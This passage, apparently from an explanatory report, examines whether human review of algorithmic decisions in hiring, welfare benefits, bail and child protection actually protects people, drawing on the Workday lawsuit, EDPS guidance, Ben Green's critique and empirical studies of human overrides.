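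The federal government has meanwhile withdrawn its guidance on AI in hiring and told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Chang argues that the agent theory survives because it rests on the wording of the statute and ordinary agency law. In June 2026 Lin also allowed most of the claims under California law to proceed. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by Duane Morris, a law firm that defends employers, she treated an employer's agent as directly liable for its own discrimination, even if the employer would not be liable under that law.

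None of these rulings decides whether Workday's tools discriminate. The company denies that they do and says in The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control. The current dispute is about whether applicants can sue together. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed a nationwide group action over age discrimination, and more than 15,000 people have joined. The plaintiffs now want larger classes for race, sex, age and disability, arguing that all the employers used the same screening technology.

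Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked Lin to break up the age group as well. It argued that the tools did not affect all applicants in the same way (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*). The company says that the case concerns three separate features, and that most customers never used the one that compares a candidate's skills with the job (Boursorama, *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*). Lin is due to hold a hearing in March 2027.

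Workday's objection is about A0 and A1 in another form. Two employers may have bought the same software, but it has much less influence where recruiters read every application than where the employer rejects everyone with a low match. If the judge accepts that this prevents a common answer, each applicant will have to show how a particular employer used the tool. Mobley would have to do that for more than 100 applications.

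## Safeguards meant to keep the tool an aid, and their limits

How much a tool decides depends on how people use it, so an organisation can try to limit its influence by changing how they work. The fullest official advice comes from the EDPS. Its 2025 report explains why having a person involved often fails to protect anybody, and its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, lists controls that EU institutions can use to assess themselves. The EDPS stresses that ticking every box does not prove legal compliance. Researchers have tested some of these controls, but others are supported by little more than a plausible argument.

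### Deciding before seeing the output

If Mr Keller had to record his own decision before the score of 87 appeared, he could not use it as his starting point, and he would have more reason to open the letter. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. Medicine and aviation used similar ones earlier, such as checklists and a pause before a diagnosis.

In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing functions on AI advice. Participants chose substitutes for ingredients in meals, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, while others had to wait or ask for it. These participants followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion straight away with an explanation. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), users often found the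 most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, which gives an office a reason to drop them.

Later results are more mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment on psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias among 373 participants, especially those who scored low on "need for cognition", a measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking. Showing people only part of the AI's solution reduced their reliance on wrong answers, but less than showing the whole solution. Predicting violence is closer to Keller's work than choosing ingredients is, because the official cannot look up the right answer.

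Committing to a view first can also make people reject good advice. Barot's (2024) review for the French data protection regulator, *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, describes research in which advice had less effect when it contradicted a person's earlier opinion, even though people had most to gain from it in those cases.

An official in a hurry can also defeat the safeguard by typing "suspend" in every box. The entries would still be useful to the office because they show how often his decisions would match the tool's output if he had not seen it, a figure used in the influence formula. For tasks that are not urgent, the EDPS suggests collecting such prior decisions to detect automation bias.

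### Showing how unsure the tool is

The EDPS checklist also recommends displaying a confidence score with each output. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, compare two ways of using such information. An organisation can withhold uncertain predictions, so that the official decides those cases unaided, or show them with a yellow warning flag. They measure uncertainty by entropy. If the model gives an event the probability p, the entropy is

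H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The result is 0 when the model's predicted probability is 0 or 100 per cent, and 1 when it is 50 per cent. The organisation chooses the threshold at which the flag appears. At 0.8, it would appear for probabilities between about 24 and 76 per cent.

Suppose Mrs Dunn's score of 87 meant an 87 per cent probability of undeclared income. Its entropy would be 0.56, so Keller would see no flag. The software was fairly confident because it had no data on the new payday. This kind of warning identifies only uncertain predictions, so it would not alert an official to a confident error.

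Withholding uncertain predictions can also disadvantage people from groups with little data, such as loan applicants with short credit histories, because models tend to be less certain about them. Those applicants would wait longer and depend more on the individual loan officer, while others received quick, assisted decisions. Sargeant and colleagues argue that withholding and flagging uncertain predictions both risk unlawful discrimination under British law, but that flagging is easier to justify because the official still sees the prediction.

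Flagging uncertain cases for a person to decide may not improve decisions, since people often misread information about uncertainty. In the physician trial with ChatGPT-5.1, cues about the model's accuracy raised physicians' scores, but each case had a correct diagnosis to find. In decisions about loans or prisoners' release, the official who takes over an uncertain case cannot predict the outcome any better than the model can.

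### Reasons for agreeing, and time to disagree

Polish counsellors and British immigration caseworkers had to write more when they disagreed with the tool. An organisation could remove that difference by requiring reasons whether staff agree or disagree. The support for this comes mainly from what staff have said about the burden of overriding, because trials have focused on the order and form of advice.

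The EDPS's own advice partly preserves the imbalance. Its report mentions that operators may have to explain why they reject an output. Its checklist provides for every override to be recorded and analysed, but for only a sample of the decision logs, for example 10 per cent, to be audited. An official who overrides the tool would know that somebody will examine the decision, while at that rate only one in ten decisions that follow the tool would be examined. The checklist also provides that all decisions should be traceable to their grounds, which could correct the imbalance if an office applied it to agreements as strictly as to overrides.

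Written reasons can also become a formality, because Keller could let a language model write different ones for each claimant without opening any letters.

The checklist also recommends a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during oversight, and breaks from demanding decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that individual review is the strongest form of control but turns into rubber-stamping when there are many cases. Keller has 12 minutes for each of his forty files in an eight-hour day. If reading a file properly takes 20 minutes, he can manage 24 a day, and the office needs two-thirds more staff to handle the same number of files.

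It would take fewer staff hours to protect time only for recommendations that would harm the claimant. If ten of his files carry a recommendation to suspend, he could spend 20 minutes on each and still have about nine minutes for each of the others. But he would be less likely to notice when the software had left a claimant underpaid.

Operators should also have the authority to override the tool in single cases. The checklist adds that they should be able to halt the whole system, without fear of reprisal, when they suspect a general fault. Keller could then halt it if he found that several flagged claimants had merely had their paydays moved.

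But people may use their authority over a decision in ways that do not help the person it affects. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that feature. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their employer's interests before fairness.

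Robodebt, the Australian scheme that sent welfare recipients automated debt notices between 2016 and 2019, shows how management can influence the way reviewers use their authority. According to the EDPS, employees formally had to review the notices, but many processed them without reviewing them because their targets rewarded volume.

The EDPS also recommends that more than one person independently review decisions with legal effects. Because the pairs in Skitka's experiment did no better than people working alone, a second reviewer would probably help more if they reviewed the file without seeing the score.

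### Checks that continue after the decision

Sampling means reopening some completed cases to see whether the official was right to agree with the tool. It is better at detecting common faults than rare ones. Suppose an office confirms 1,000 suspensions and reviews 100 chosen at random. If 50 of the 1,000 are wrong, the sample will almost certainly include at least one. If only ten are wrong, there is about a 35 per cent chance that it includes none.

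The EDPS points out that sampling comes too late for people already harmed, and that errors outside the sample may go undetected. It recommends reviewing more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. Reviewers need the claimant's file as well as the log.

Planted errors can keep staff alert as well as measure how closely they follow a tool. Airport screening systems insert fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately show the screener whether they missed one. The EDPS recommends similar tests because people become less vigilant when a system seldom fails.

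Many benefits cases have no clear answer, whereas an X-ray image either contains a gun or does not. Staff may also learn to recognise the tests, and managers can only plant errors they have thought of. An office that had never considered a moved payday would not have tested for one, so Keller could pass every test and still suspend Mrs Dunn's allowance.

The checklist also recommends periodically testing staff without the tool and rotating them between tasks, to preserve their ability to judge a case. The evidence for this remedy is weak, since detection rates fell in the Polish colonoscopy study even though the doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI. An office could use closed files for practice, so that no claimant would suffer if an official had lost the skill.

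The last safeguard is an expiry date, after which the office could not use the tool unless it justified the tool again with recent evidence. This suits a gradual shift in influence, because there may never be an event that prompts a review. The EDPS wants institutions to reassess oversight when the system is updated, but that would miss a change in how staff use the same software.

Johann Laux, whose proposals the EDPS report summarises, suggests two partial safeguards, written justifications for using a system and limited terms for the people who supervise it. However, renewing a system's use can become automatic. An office with no staff who can still work without the software will struggle to refuse renewal, even when the evidence supports refusing. Having staff practise without the software therefore also keeps the office able to refuse.

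### Treating the tool as if it acted alone

Under the EDPS's presumption of automation by default, an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a tool should arrange its safeguards as though the tool were deciding. At the benefits office, Keller's signature would no longer count as protection by itself. Managers would have to ask whether they could accept the number of mistakes that would result if every warning led to a suspension. The checklist has one set of controls for all systems that make decisions or recommendations, and another for systems that operators supervise. An office that applied the presumption would need both, so it would have to add workload limits, the power to halt the system and sampling.

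The EDPS takes its conditions for effective oversight from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sterz and colleagues. Like Wagner, they want the reviewer to have the information and freedom needed to override the output. They also want the reviewer's intentions to fit the role. A target for closed files could change what Keller is trying to achieve.

The proposal leaves open how much reliance counts as heavy. Its remedy for unreliable human oversight is also, in part, more human oversight. The EDPS partly answers this by calling oversight one measure among several, and adds in the checklist that an institution should not put a system into use if people must intervene frequently to prevent harm.

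### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that oversight rules can do what legislators expect. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 relied on human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all of them assume people can reliably correct algorithms, and that hardly any evidence supports this assumption.

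Governments usually adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is sound can be harder than making one. Explanations of the tool's output do not necessarily help, and may increase trust in wrong advice. Green also finds a contradiction in *Loomis*. A risk score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to show it to a judge if it is not allowed to alter the sentence.

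His other objection is that having a human reviewer makes a bad tool easier to defend. If officials would trust an algorithm only if staff often overrode it, he thinks they should improve it or stop using it. Oversight also shifts blame to the staff who use the tool. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The people who bought the system had more control over that risk than the detective who used it.

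Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, apply the same criticism to the phrase "human in the loop". They compare its use to greenwashing, because a company can reassure the public with it without explaining what the person does or whether that has any effect.

Green would replace this reliance on individual reviewers with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify the tool in writing. The proposal would forbid some uses however accurate the tool was. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and whether rigorous, transparent tests show that the tool is trustworthy.

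| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides mostly or entirely | People decide, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together would have to test the combination, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with practitioners, and monitor the tool in use. The public or an elected body would review the agency's justification, and the agency could not use the tool without approval. Green models the approval requirement on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

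Mrs Dunn's case belongs on the right of the table, because the word "may" requires discretion. The office has not shown that its software is trustworthy, so under Green's scheme Keller would decide without it.

Oversight may be useful even if it is unreliable. Sterz and colleagues treat its purpose as reducing risk. A reviewer who catches a third of a tool's errors still helps the claimants in those cases, provided that managers do not use the reviewer as an excuse to buy a worse tool. Green accepts that better design may help, including making people decide before they see the tool's output, but doubts it can solve the whole problem. He also points out that perfect oversight would not justify a tool whose purpose is unjust.

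Another reply is that institutions can fail much as individuals do. Council members may read an agency's favourable report as uncritically as Keller reads a score, and New York City has enforced its hiring law only weakly. Prior approval also takes time and money, which may lead small agencies to avoid useful tools. The EDPS has nevertheless adopted part of Green's proposal, recommending public evaluation and approval before deployment alongside human oversight.

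### Whether overrides make decisions better

Most of the safeguards above assume that people improve decisions when they override a tool. The strongest evidence against this comes from bail courts. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who received a risk assessment and often overrode it.

The researchers could not see whether detained defendants would have missed court or committed a crime if released. But the courts assigned cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges dealt with similar people. This let the researchers use the outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges to help estimate what would have happened to those whom strict judges detained. They then compared each judge with the algorithm releasing the same share of defendants, so that a judge would not look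 worse merely for preferring to release more people.

Overrides raised pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent of the average rate. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the sample contained only 62 judges, so the 10 per cent who did better than the algorithm were about six people.

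The successful judges had similar experience to the others and overrode the tool about as often, for similar defendants. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also became stricter after another defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime.

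A court that ordered judges to follow the recommendation would probably reduce misconduct on average, but it would also stop the few judges whose overrides improve on the recommendation. A high override rate is weak evidence of whether a judge is one of them. To find out, the court would have to measure the results of each judge's overrides, which it can do only when it can observe enough outcomes.

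*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, then soon returned to their normal practice. This electoral pressure did not help, as misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) makes a broader comparison, using 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 to compare people working with AI against people alone and AI alone. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combinations outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

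Human-AI combinations tended to lose when people made decisions and gain when they created something, such as a text. They also gained where people were better than the AI and lost where the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the overall loss disappeared in the studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since built a version of the analysis that adds new studies automatically, and it again shows combinations beating people alone but falling short of the better of the two. As AI improves, it will outperform people on more tasks, and human reviewers may make results worse more often.

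These results do not mean that a benefits office should remove Keller, because they compare average performance on tasks researchers can score. An office may not know in advance whether its staff or its software will perform better. Green himself cites a study of a child-protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

Field trials in child protection also support giving workers a tool while leaving the decision to them. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills randomly gave workers algorithmic support in a trial with 4,681 participants or cases. Hospital admissions for child injuries were 29 per cent lower than when workers decided without it. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score directed more services and foster placements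 to the children at highest risk, and later referrals for maltreatment fell. The study found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. Neither result shows what the algorithm would have achieved alone.

Evidence from parole in Georgia is harder to interpret. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined 8,352 cases near the cut-offs between levels of supervision. Officers followed the tool's recommendation in 74 per cent of them, chose stricter supervision in 15 per cent and lighter in 11 per cent. Stricter overrides reduced new arrests within three years, while lighter ones had no significant effect. The officers may have known whom to watch, or closer supervision may prevent crime for almost anyone, in which case they could have achieved a similar reduction by choosing people at random.

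Replacing human judgement also made one office less effective. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) tested having an algorithm, rather than managers, assign cases to analysts at a Peruvian environmental agency. The algorithm reduced the share of cases finished on time by five percentage points. Suggesting completion dates without overriding the managers' choices raised that share by about four points.

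### Open automation with a right of appeal

If reviewers often add nothing or make decisions worse, an office could publicly acknowledge that software suspends payments, explain each suspension and give claimants a quick appeal to a person. Mrs Dunn's notice now carries Keller's name and gives her nothing to dispute. Under this arrangement, it would state that two wages in April had caused the suspension, and she could answer that her payday had moved. Managers could no longer blame Keller for the suspension.

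The arrangement depends on people appealing. Green objects that it puts the burden on individuals after the harm has occurred, and that many lack the knowledge or means to appeal. If software suspends 1,000 payments and 200 of the suspensions are wrong, those that nobody appeals may never be corrected.

| Arrangement | Assumption | Wrong suspensions corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal review | Officials catch 5% of errors | 10 |
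| Open automation, ordinary appeal | 10% of those wronged appeal, and nine in ten succeed | 18 |
| Careful review | Officials catch half of the errors | 100 |
| Open automation, payment continues until a person has heard the claimant | 60% of those wronged reply, and nine in ten succeed | 108 |

On these invented figures, open automation does better than nominal review even when few claimants appeal. It competes with careful review only if claimants can easily respond before they lose money. The table leaves out claimants who should have lost their payments but persuade an official otherwise, and it assumes the appeal official reads the file. An official who treats the computer's decision as probably right would correct fewer errors.

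In the EU, the office would also need a law authorising the automated decision. Even then, software could not consider circumstances that nobody had foreseen. Openly automating decisions therefore suits a rule about income ceilings better than a power that an official "may" use.

### Accuracy and the claim to be judged by a person

People may want a human to judge their case even if a computer would be more accurate. Green mentions the view that a general right to a human decision may be unwise, but also the view that justice in the individual case requires human judgement where the decision involves ethics and context.

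*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) examines how affected people view human involvement in algorithmic decisions. The researchers interviewed 21 people who rent out holiday homes, then gave 223 participants descriptions of how a city might detect illegal rentals. Participants thought a person working with an algorithm was more able, benevolent and honest than full automation. Those who saw the decision-maker as able and honest also tended to consider the process fair. Earlier studies had often found no clear difference between decisions made with and without a person.

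The participants judged a description of the process, so the result does not show that human review made decisions fairer. An office could gain the same trust by putting Keller's name on a notice he had barely considered.

The bail study could use accuracy as its standard because the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The office handling Mrs Dunn's case has wider discretion. Even if she had earned too much in April, the statute would have let Keller give her another month so that she didn't fall behind with the rent. No later event can show whether that would have been the right decision, so experiments that measure the accuracy of predictions cannot establish whether a person or a machine should make it. Her claim to a human decision requires somebody to consider such reasons, and Keller did not do that by pressing the button.
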